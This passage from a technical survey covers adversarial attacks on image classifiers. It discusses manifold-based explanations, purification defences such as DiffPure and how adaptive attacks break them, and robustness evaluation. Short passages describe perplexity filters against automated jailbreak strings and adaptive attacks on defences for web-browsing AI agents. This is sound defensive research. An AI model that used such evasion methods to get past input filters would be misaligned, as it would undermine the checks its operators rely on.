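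Noise also gives the manifold thickness. Rounding each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to a whole brightness step shifts the image by an L2 distance of about √(3,072/12)/255 ≈ 0.06, and sensor noise with a standard deviation of one brightness step shifts it by about 0.22. The unrestricted attacks that Shamir and colleagues ran on a CIFAR-10 network succeeded at an average distance of about 0.30. An attacked image can therefore be about as close to a noiseless picture as an ordinary photograph is. Kindermans and Staats ran into the same problem when they added Gaussian noise to their curves. A random perturbation and an attack of the same length are equally likely under that noise, but the attack causes far more errors.

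The thickness differs from one photograph to the next. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate how probable a 64 by 64 greyscale ImageNet picture is, and used it to measure the dimension of the data around each picture x at a chosen scale. Suppose that someone adds noise of variance t to x, and the best possible denoiser tries to remove it. The denoiser can remove noise that points off the manifold but cannot distinguish noise along the manifold from real variation. It therefore leaves a squared error of about t for each on-manifold dimension, which gives

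d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) · E‖x − x̂(y)‖²,

where y is the noisy picture and x̂(y) the denoiser's estimate of x.

For any t between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², d_eff varied between images across almost the whole range from 0 to the maximum of 4,096. It was low around images of small objects on blank backgrounds and close to the maximum around dense textures. Changing every pixel value by 8/255, a standard attack size, corresponds to t ≈ 0.001, which is within this range, so some photographs may have hardly any off-manifold directions at that scale. Below about t = 10⁻⁵, the rounding of pixel values makes the estimates less reliable.

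### How each estimate can mislead

Nearest neighbours are the simplest substitute for the manifold. But a photograph's nearest neighbours in a dataset are usually much further away than any perturbation under test, so they show how pictures differ from each other but provide little information about how one picture can vary slightly. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists a neighbourhood-based estimate of dimension among existing detectors of adversarial examples. If such a detector works, attacked images have unusual neighbourhoods, but that doesn't show which direction the attack moved them.

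Principal component analysis fits one flat subspace to a whole set of images. If the data lie on a circle, the two principal directions have equal variance, even though at the top of the circle one runs along the data and the other leaves it. The problem is larger for photographs, where sliding a sharp edge across a picture is one degree of freedom but changes the picture along many principal directions. A flat subspace large enough to hold a curved manifold therefore also contains many directions that lead off it.

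An autoencoder can follow the curve, but it rebuilds photographs imperfectly. The one that Shamir and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 produced images at an average L2 distance of 7.88 from the originals, about 26 times the length of a successful attack. (They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001, which would mean a distance of about 0.55. The two figures don't match, but either is longer than the attack.)

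No single probability threshold could separate natural images from unnatural ones, although probability looks like a more direct criterion because an image off the manifold should be improbable. In Guth and colleagues' model, the probabilities of ordinary test pictures differ by a factor of up to about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, and a plain grey rectangle is more probable than any of the photographs they show as examples. Lowering a photograph's contrast also makes it more probable, and an attack that smoothed out some texture might even do the same.

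The best substitute for finding directions is probably the score, the gradient of the log-probability, which a diffusion model learns. Stanczuk and colleagues proved, and *TCFG* (2025) repeats, that the score is almost perpendicular to the manifold when the noise is very small. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* uses a related method to estimate the local dimension from a diffusion model's training loss, and includes tests with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a large image generator, but this gives the number of directions and not the directions themselves. The result about the score also holds in the limit of very little noise, where rounding and sensor noise dominate a real photograph.

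### Attacks confined to an autoencoder's manifold

Shamir and colleagues tested their dimpled manifold model by forcing attacks to stay on an estimated manifold or to leave it. For CIFAR-10, they trained an autoencoder with a 128-number code on images of planes and cars only. To find the tangent space at an image, they nudged each number in its code and decoded the result, which gave 128 directions. They ran an L2 attack that projected every gradient step onto the tangent space or onto the space perpendicular to it, and stopped once the network's classification changed.

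The on-manifold attacks needed an average distance of 1.87, compared with 0.305 for the off-manifold attacks. The on-manifold changes also made more visual sense. One that changed the label from "plane" to "bird" coloured the plane and shortened its wings.

The distances are weaker evidence than they look that networks are especially fragile off the manifold, because they compare attacks using 128 directions along the manifold with attacks using 2,944 directions off it. As with the restricted attacks that Godfrey studied, an attacker confined to k random directions out of D has to move about √(D/k) times as far as an unrestricted one. For CIFAR-10 that is 4.9 times as far, even if the 128 directions have nothing to do with real images.

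| Dataset | On-manifold directions | On-manifold distance relative to unrestricted attack | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where staying on the manifold hindered the attacker more than chance would predict. On MNIST and ImageNet, the on-manifold directions were more useful to the attacker than random ones. This is a problem for the dimpled manifold model, in which the network's output changes most steeply perpendicular to the manifold.

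Shamir and colleagues also split the unrestricted perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The whole perturbation was 3.68 times as long as its on-manifold part on MNIST, 5.59 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 times on ImageNet. They compared these ratios with chance and suggested that the MNIST ratio was below chance because a linear classifier can handle the digits. For a nearly linear network, these ratios should equal the relative distances in the table, and they roughly do, so this measurement nearly repeats the one in the table.

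The same goes for their finding that the on-manifold part alone produced only 2% to 8% of the attack's effect on the network's scores. When a perturbation follows the gradient of a nearly linear network, each part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The on-manifold part makes up about 7% of the squared length on MNIST and 3% on the other two datasets.

### Attacks with a generative model and with principal directions

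Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They approximated the manifold in two ways and found that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones.

In the first, they ran latent attacks like those of Stutz and colleagues, changing an image's code in a generative model instead of its pixels. They conditioned the generative model on the image's class, so that the correct label should stay the same. The table shows the networks' accuracy under this attack and an ordinary pixel attack.

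| Dataset | Training | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against ordinary networks, the latent attack did better only on CIFAR-10, and by just two percentage points. It did far better against the adversarially trained networks, but their training had used pixel attacks. Against networks trained on latent attacks, the pixel attack did better. On CIFAR-10, such a network had 26.66% accuracy under latent attack and 3.21% under pixel attack.

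The two attacks are also measured in different units. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each value by up to 8/255, and the latent attack could change the code by up to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limit based on the quality of the generated images, which they acknowledge can be far from the originals. Some errors may even come from the generative model's imperfect copy of the photograph, before any attack is applied.

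Training against latent attacks improved accuracy on clean images of letters, where the manifold was known. Here it raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%, a further sign that the manifold estimate for CIFAR-10 was poor.

The second approximation allows a fairer comparison. Xiao and colleagues computed the principal directions of each CIFAR-10 class and gave every attack the same L2 limit. An ordinary network had 12% accuracy when the attack could use only the 500 directions with the most variance, 22% with only the 500 with the least, and 5.27% when the attack was unrestricted. They report the same ordering for an adversarially trained network attacked along 1,000 directions, but their sentence giving the figures, 58.74% and 66.43%, is inconsistent about which attack each belongs to.

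The top 500 directions are "on-manifold" only in a loose sense. If the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is about 30, at least 470 of the 500 dimensions they span lead off the manifold at any one photograph. The more successful attack may therefore also have left the manifold, but in directions along which photographs vary a lot across the dataset.

### Do the two findings conflict?

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Held fixed | Measured | Counted as on-manifold | Compared with |
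|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues | Success of the attack | Average L2 distance | 128 autoencoder directions | The other 2,944 directions |
| Xiao and colleagues, latent | A separate limit for each attack | Accuracy | Output of a generative model | Any change of up to 8/255 per value |
| Xiao and colleagues, principal directions | L2 length | Accuracy | Top 500 directions | Bottom 500 directions |

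The latent attack's success rate depends on the limit set on the code, so it can't contradict Shamir's result. The other two tests mostly agree once we account for the number of directions. On MNIST, an attacker confined to 16 random off-manifold directions would have to move an image about seven times as far as an unrestricted attacker, but one confined to Shamir's 16 on-manifold directions had to move it only 3.6 times as far. With the same number of directions, the on-manifold attack is stronger, as Xiao and colleagues found with principal directions. The off-manifold attack is stronger in Shamir's test because it can use 768 directions.

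CIFAR-10 remains a partial exception. Shamir's 128 directions were somewhat less useful than random ones, while Xiao's top 500 were more useful than the bottom 500. These results could easily be consistent, because the two estimates of the manifold are so different. The autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and comparing the top and bottom 500 directions leaves out the 2,072 in the middle, where the network may be more sensitive.

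In Xiao and colleagues' theory, the data follow Gaussian distributions and the loss measures how improbable a point is. When the variance off the manifold is zero, an unrestricted attack can raise the loss to infinity by leaving the manifold. This result even favours Shamir's side, but the loss would be infinite off the manifold whether or not the classifier gave the right answer there.

### Measurements with diffusion models

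Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, call a direction around an image off-manifold if the score pulls back strongly after a small step in that direction, and on-manifold if the pull is weak. They added noise to perturbed CIFAR-10 images and let a diffusion model remove it, using the same random numbers each time. A cluster of perturbed copies of one photograph shrank from a radius of 1.004 to 0.241. The shrinkage started at the rate they predicted for off-manifold directions and slowed towards the on-manifold rate, which suggests that the model mainly removes the off-manifold part of the perturbation.

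These figures also give a rough count of on-manifold directions, if we assume that the model keeps the on-manifold part of a random perturbation and deletes the rest. With 10 steps of noise, 55% of the perturbation's length survived. That is 30% of its squared length, which corresponds to about 940 of the 3,072 directions. With 150 steps, 20% of the length survived, or about 120 directions. The assumption is crude, since the model may only shrink the off-manifold part, but the eightfold difference fits Guth and colleagues' finding that the dimension depends on the scale.

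A diffusion model doesn't provide a simple measure of distance to the manifold either. Attacked images were an average of 1.08 from the clean photograph before the model processed them and 3.64 afterward. The model moves clean photographs too, so how far it moves an image is weak evidence of how far the image was from the manifold.

Two other recent studies examine networks' internal representations of images rather than the pixels. *GeoDetect* (2026) found that, in CLIP's representation, attacked images have more of their energy in directions that clean images rarely use. An attack on CLIP is designed to distort that representation, and could do so without taking the image itself off the manifold. *NatADiff* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate images that fool a classifier. In two-dimensional maps of a network's features, these images fell between the true class and the target class.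 They are evidence that networks fail on fairly natural images, although people may also find an image between two classes ambiguous.

None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to split an ordinary attack on a photograph into on-manifold and off-manifold parts with a diffusion model, compare the split with that of random noise, and repeat the comparison at several noise levels.

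### Can "off-manifold" excuse an error?

Excusing a classifier's mistake because the attack left the manifold requires a test that places the original photograph on the manifold and the attacked copy off it. Shamir's autoencoder cannot do this. The average photograph is already 7.88 away from its reconstruction, and a step of 0.305 at right angles to that gap increases the distance by less than 0.1%. A stricter standard of naturalness would not help much. If a perturbation of 0.305 counts as off the manifold because of its length, so does sensor noise of the same length, about 1.4 brightness steps per value, which users expect a classifier to handle.

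Random noise also poses a problem for the excuse. If about 30 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions lie along the manifold, or even 128, as in Shamir's autoencoder, more than 95% of a random perturbation's expected squared length points off it. Yet Yuezhang and Wei found that only a small share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images were vulnerable to random perturbations of the same length as the attack. When they turned random perturbations towards the attack direction, keeping their length fixed, the network's accuracy typically fell from 75% to 25% within about a tenth of the turn. If the network still classifies images correctly after most off-manifold steps of this size, leaving the manifold is not enough to explain its errors. By Guth and colleagues' measure, nearly every direction around a densely textured picture lies along the manifold, so an attack on such a picture would hardly leave it and the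 excuse would not apply. Current estimates are also too coarse to justify excusing particular errors.

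## Defences that use the manifold, and how they fared under attack

An estimate of the data manifold may prevent some errors even if it is too coarse to show which errors are excusable. If attacks mostly push images off the manifold, a defender can move each incoming image back onto it before classifying it, or refuse to classify images that lie too far away. The first approach, called purification, leaves the classifier unchanged, so a developer can add it to a network already in use.

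Exact purification is easy in the earlier example in the plane, where all data lie on the horizontal axis. The purifier sets x₂ to zero, and the fragile classifier, which predicts B when x₁ + 2x₂ > 0, then gives the same answers as the robust one that uses only x₁. Nobody can write down such a projection for photographs, so purification defences use generative models instead.

### Three purification algorithms

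Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. After training on clean images, the set of all its possible outputs serves as a stand-in for the data manifold. For each input x, Defense-GAN searches for the closest output,

z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂²,

and passes G(z*) to the classifier in place of x. The search takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps from several random starting points. With a perfect generator, a clean image would come out almost unchanged, while the off-manifold part of a perturbation would disappear.

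Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Attacks prepared on a substitute network lowered the accuracy of undefended classifiers by up to 70%, and Defense-GAN restored much of the lost accuracy. They reported that the defence was consistently effective against several kinds of attack. They expected gradient attacks on the full system to be difficult, because the gradient has to pass through every step of the search.

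PixelDefend works with probabilities. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, so the probability of a whole image is the product

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Ideally, the purifier would find the most probable image within an L∞ distance ε_defend of the input. That search is intractable, so PixelDefend replaces the image's values one at a time, each with the most probable value in the allowed range. The range has to be wider than the attacker's, but not so wide that purification changes what the picture shows. The team reported that, under the strongest attack they tried, PixelDefend raised accuracy from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST.

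DiffPure, which appeared in 2022, uses a diffusion model. It first mixes the input with random noise:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n,

where n is Gaussian noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The noise drowns the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, and too much also erases the object in the picture.

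If the diffusion model were perfect, the probability of ending up with a particular purified image x̂ would be proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) ),

a formula that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) cite in *DiffBreak*. The first factor is close to zero for unnatural images, and the second favours images close to the input. The output should therefore be a natural image that resembles the input. According to Yuezhang and Wei, the DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, without any adversarial training of the classifier.

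### Attacks that take the purifier into account

These first results depended on attacks that ignored the purifier or handled it badly. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and treats the purifier and the classifier as one system. For a purifier T and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes f(T(x + δ)) wrong, and so needs to know how T responds to small changes in its input.

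PixelDefend's designers thought gradient attacks through its purifier were impractical, because the gradient vanishes on its way through thousands of pixel predictions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this by running the real purifier to get the classifier's answer, but computing the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This approximation works when a purifier changes images only slightly. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust. Kindermans and Staats cite the same paper as having also defeated Defense-GAN.

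The approximation misleads the attacker when the purifier is a diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to the fact that diffusion purifiers change even clean images more than blurring and JPEG compression do, which barely change them. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists further obstacles: the gradient can vanish or explode over many denoising steps, storing every step takes a lot of memory, and the noise differs on each run. DiffPure's own evaluation used approximate gradients to save memory.

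*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) cites a stronger evaluation by Lee and Kim (2023) as evidence that diffusion purifiers can lose much of their reported robustness. MEFA computes the exact gradient by recalculating each denoising step when needed instead of storing them all, which roughly doubles the running time. Kassis and colleagues also computed exact gradients, after finding mistakes in several earlier attempts to do so.

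The table compares accuracy under attack before and after re-evaluation. The limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Reported earlier | Re-evaluated | How the new test handled random outputs | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Output is not random | Athalye and colleagues |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 42.75% | Average over 50 purifications | Du and colleagues |
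| DiffPure, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 40.93% | 22% | Average over 50 purifications | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 44.39% | 34% | Average over 50 purifications | Du and colleagues |
| Energy-based purifier | CIFAR-10 | 54.90% | 6.08% | Average over 50 purifications | Du and colleagues |
| MimicDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | 92.67% | 25.78% | Majority vote of 128 purifications | Kassis and colleagues |

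The energy-based purifier moves an image through 1,500 small, noisy steps towards regions its model scores as more natural. Du and colleagues had to train a smoother version of the model to compute exact gradients. The older attack left that version with 49.80% accuracy, so the change of model explains little of the fall to 6.08%. The older attack barely worked against DiffPure, which kept 86.08% accuracy.

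MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its original evaluation did not compute the gradient through this guidance, so the attack had almost no gradient information to use.

These tests used small samples because each attack takes a lot of computation. Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, and Kassis and colleagues used 256 from each dataset. The ImageNet figures could easily be off by several percentage points.

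DiffPure still had 77.65% accuracy when Du and colleagues limited perturbations to an L2 norm of 0.5. But when the limit was 8/255 in L∞, its accuracy fell far short of the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network reached on CIFAR-10.

Newer applications show the same gap between attackers who know the defence and attackers who don't. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image transformations as protection for AI agents that look at web pages. On 60 web-shop pages, an attack that took the defence into account reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise.

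### What randomness does to the score

DiffPure adds new noise each time it purifies an image, so the classifier may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. With one purification per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they purified each image ten times and counted a single mistake as a failure, robust accuracy was 17.19%. A majority vote over the ten purified copies gave 39.45%.

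The right way to count depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, point out that a single test understates the risk from someone who can resubmit the same image. A spammer can usually do this, but someone attacking a login system may be locked out after a few failures.

The strictest count also gets stricter as the number of runs grows. If each purification of an image fails independently 5% of the time, the image has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten runs, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving 128. MimicDiffusion's score of 2.73%, which counted one mistake in 128 runs as a failure, therefore isn't comparable with DiffPure's 17.19% over ten runs. MimicDiffusion's 25.78% under majority vote is a better measure of how far its accuracy fell.

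Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. DiffAttack reported that its attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and averaged over 50 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%. An attack that stops at the first failed purification may have succeeded because of an unlucky draw of the noise, not because it found a reliable perturbation.

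Majority voting over many noisy copies helps against changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, because the noise masks them. Kassis and colleagues therefore tried changes that vary smoothly across the picture, and limited them by how similar the two images look instead of with a norm ball. Under this attack, DiffPure and a related purifier had at most 3.13% accuracy across the classifiers tested, even with majority voting. Natural pictures also vary smoothly, for example with the lighting, so part of such a change may lie along the manifold, and a purifier is not designed to remove that part.

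### A sound idea or a second network to attack?

Kindermans and Staats think that the failure of Defense-GAN and PixelDefend is "not conceptual but practical", because a good manifold is hard to learn. Their evidence comes from the Squiggles curves, on which attacks confined to the manifold did little damage. A purifier that returned every attacked curve to the manifold without moving it much should therefore remove most of the danger. If they are right, better generative models should make purification work.

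The competing explanation is that a learned purifier has off-manifold errors of its own. In the plane, suppose that training on clean data produces the purifier

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + a · x₂, 0).

On clean data x₂ is zero, so this purifier is perfect for every value of a. But with a = 2, putting it in front of the robust classifier, x₁ > 0, turns the combined system into the fragile one, x₁ + 2x₂ > 0.

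Diffusion models should be less prone to this fault because they are trained on noisy images. If the purifier in the plane is trained to recover clean points from points with random vertical noise, any nonzero a increases its error, so training moves a towards zero. But random noise rarely points in the directions an attacker would choose, so a network may remove it well on average and still fail under attack.

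Kassis and colleagues argue for this second explanation. They present a theorem that an attack with accurate gradients targets the diffusion model and makes its outputs follow an adversarial distribution. But the theorem shows only that the attack maximises the chance of error for the purifier and classifier together, as any gradient attack on the combined system does. It does not determine whether the purified images are unnatural.

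A purified image that the system gets wrong could be one of three things:

- an unnatural image, because the purifier failed to reach the manifold;
- a natural-looking image of another class, because the purifier moved too far along the manifold;
- a natural image of the original class that the classifier misreads.

Even a perfect purifier would not prevent the last kind of failure. If an attacker finds a misclassified image that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, exact projection returns the same image and the classifier still gets it wrong. Xiao and colleagues' latent attacks are weak evidence that such errors are common on CIFAR-10.

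Better models have helped. At the same limit on the same dataset, robust accuracy rose from 9% with PixelDefend to around 40% with DiffPure, even though the later attacks used exact gradients. Randomness could account for part of the gain, but another of Du and colleagues' experiments suggests that the learned images matter too. They protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different datasets:

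| Purifier's training images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Food pictures | 82.75% | 7.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 35.48% |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures | 90.43% | 37.89% |

All three purifiers add noise and then remove it, so noise alone doesn't explain the large difference between the first and the other two. A purifier protects better when it has learned the right kind of image, which fits Kindermans and Staats's explanation. But broader training on ImageNet pictures made little difference, and the gain of 2.4 percentage points could be chance with 510 test images.

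Even so, DiffPure still fails on more than half of the attacked images, and the newer MimicDiffusion did worse under majority vote. Diffusion models can generate convincing photographs from noise, so poor image quality is unlikely to explain the remaining failures. A purifier also has to find the right photograph when an attacker has chosen the input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers rarely restored the response to the original clean image, and more often smoothed or redirected the perturbation. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that earlier research on diffusion purification had not directly examined whether realistic output contributes to robustness.

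The results since 2022 therefore give some support to both explanations, but more to the second for the remaining failures. The first is hard to rule out, because one can always attribute a purifier's failure to an imperfect model of the manifold. Sorting the failures into the three groups above would test the explanations better than another overall score would.

### Rejecting improbable images and text

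A defender who cannot repair an input may still be able to reject it. Song and colleagues compared each new image with the N training images. If T of these are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

An image less probable than nearly all the training images gets a very low p-value. For clean CIFAR-10 test images, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so rejecting every image below 0.05 would exclude about 5% of clean images. Attacked images had lower p-values, and the test worked best against attacks that made larger changes.

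Random perturbations also made images improbable but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less, which suggests that the test measures how unusual an image is rather than how likely the network is to misclassify it.

The same idea applies to language models, which assign a probability to each word, or piece of a word, given the text before it. A filter can compute the perplexity of a prompt with n words,

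perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ),

and reject prompts above a threshold. A string of random-looking characters, which some automated attacks produce, has a much higher perplexity than an ordinary sentence. Lowering the threshold catches more of these strings but also rejects more harmless prompts.

False alarms matter a great deal when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and rejects 5% of harmless prompts will reject about 50 harmless prompts for every attack it catches. Perplexity filters can also miss attacks written in ordinary language and reject harmless but unusual text, such as computer code.

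### Guarantees along the manifold

Purification and filtering come without a guarantee that no attack will succeed. Randomized smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an input, does provide one. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, would get the same class, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

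can change the result of the vote. This guarantee covers a ball, most of whose directions lead off the manifold.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani et al., 2026) shapes the noise to match the data instead. For each image x, the method finds the 500 nearest images in the dataset and computes their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far they spread in each direction. It then draws the noise from a Gaussian with covariance σ²Σ, so the noise is larger in directions where the neighbours differ more and zero where they don't differ at all.

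The proof rescales the space so that the neighbours spread equally in every remaining direction. The noise is then equally strong in all of them, and the ordinary guarantee applies. Undoing the rescaling stretches the ball into an ellipsoid around x. Along the jth principal direction, where the neighbours have variance λⱼ, the ellipsoid extends a distance of

r · √λⱼ.

Niazi and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They counted an image as certified if the vote was correct and the guarantee covered any distance above zero. At σ = 0.5, manifold smoothing certified about 92% of 100 test images and ordinary smoothing only 45%, but the ordinary noise was more than six times as long. The team therefore also compared kinds of noise with the same average squared length:

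| Noise | Certified at σ = 0.5 | Certified at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in every direction of the image space | 80% | 47% |
| Equal in the directions the neighbours span | 89% | 82% |
| Matched to the neighbours' variance | 91% | 86% |

Most of the advantage comes from keeping the noise within the directions that the neighbours span. Matching the noise's strength to the neighbours' variance adds only a few points.

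The number of noisy copies limits the size of the ellipsoid. Each certificate used 100 copies, and at the 99.9% confidence level, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least about 0.933. The radius r is therefore at most about 1.5σ. At σ = 0.5, the ellipsoid extends no further than three quarters of the neighbours' standard deviation in any principal direction.

The guarantee also leaves out nearly every direction an attacker could take. The pictures have 150,528 values, but 500 neighbours span at most 500 directions. The certificate doesn't cover even the smallest step outside these directions, because the ellipsoid has no thickness there. In the plane, the method would add noise only along the horizontal axis and give the same certificate to the robust classifier and the fragile one. Someone who holds the artefact view may find this acceptable, but the certificate offers little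 protection against the pixel attacks that purification tries to stop. Niazi and colleagues present the method as protection against natural variation, not adversarial perturbations.

Even within the ellipsoid, the certificate guarantees the same class for x and a nearby image z only if the system uses noise shaped by the neighbours of x for both. A system that receives only z would look up the neighbours of z and might use differently shaped noise, in which case the certificate doesn't cover its answer.

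The neighbours may also differ in the wrong ways. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that distances between pictures are more meaningful for aligned faces than for ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere. Even among faces, the nearest pictures usually show other people with other expressions. Their example perturbations alter smiles and open or close mouths, although the network's task is to detect a smile. If a smile disappears within the ellipsoid, the certificate guarantees that the network will still report one, much as the certified digit classifier kept its original label after the image had changed into what people saw as a different digit.

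## How to evaluate a defence under each view

DiffPure's score under pixel attacks mostly measures robustness to changes that leave the data manifold, while the manifold-smoothing certificate covers only changes in directions that an image's neighbours span. Ranking the two defences by these figures therefore requires first deciding which failures matter.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for evaluating a defence: to stop a real attacker, to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine learning is from human abilities. The first fits the threat-model view, and the other two fit the full-robustness view. The worst case matters even without an attacker, because random tests can easily miss rare failures that an attack would find. None of the three reasons quite fits the artefact view, whose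 supporters mainly want to know how well a network has learned its task.

### What each view would measure

On the artefact view, a network fails on an image if a change along the manifold makes its answer wrong while the correct label stays the same. The latent attack of Stutz and colleagues estimates how often this happens. To keep the label fixed on real data, they trained a separate generative model for each class, so that changing the latent code of a handwritten 5 should produce another 5. People still have to check the labels because the models are imperfect. Some generated characters were irregular enough to fall outside the true manifold, and on photographs of faces the quality of the models clearly limited the attack.

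Stutz and colleagues also report attack success rates only for images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network has 90% clean accuracy and the attack succeeds on 20% of those correctly classified images, its accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, not 80%.

Under the full-robustness view, the right measure of a defence is its worst-case accuracy over the whole norm ball. One alternative is the average distance from an image to the nearest error, which doesn't require choosing ε. Since a network can resist one kind of perturbation and fail under another, it also makes sense to test several norms. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, tests L∞, L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes to all values).

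On the threat-model view, a defence is judged by how often a particular attacker succeeds within a budget of queries, time or money. For a malware author, success means getting the detector to pass a malicious program, not getting it to flag a harmless one. Carlini and colleagues want even papers that are not about security to state a threat model, because without one there may be no experiment that could refute the claim that a defence works.

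They also advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the system's outputs. Fresh random noise on every run qualifies, but a fixed vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

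### The standard test

Robust accuracy originally meant accuracy under projected gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which also notes how sensitive such results are to the attack's settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), so that evaluators would not have to choose any settings. It combines four attacks:

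- APGD-CE is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size and follows the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

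The DLR loss addresses the vanishing gradients that may have inflated the measured robustness of the networks trained for thousands of epochs. In its simplest form, it depends on a ratio of differences between scores. If a network's three highest scores for an image are 10, 4 and 1, the ratio is (10 − 4)/(10 − 1). Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change it.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each fool a different 30% of the images, accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 40% against an attacker who can use both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already recommended taking the best attack for each image.

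*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its top CIFAR-10 entry is the 2024 network with 73.71% robust accuracy, and its top CIFAR-100 entry has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard tool, but the leaderboard has hardly changed lately. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained networks in four of the leaderboard's categories, and the newest of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 category date from 2024.

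Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of these networks with that of ordinary ones. In the main CIFAR-10 category, their accuracy was on average 12.0 percentage points below that of the best ordinary network and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were 29.5 and 17.5 points. In about half of the design-matched comparisons, Bunzel used a related design because no figure existed for the exact one. Someone who holds the artefact view would see these gaps as the main result, since they are extra errors on natural images.

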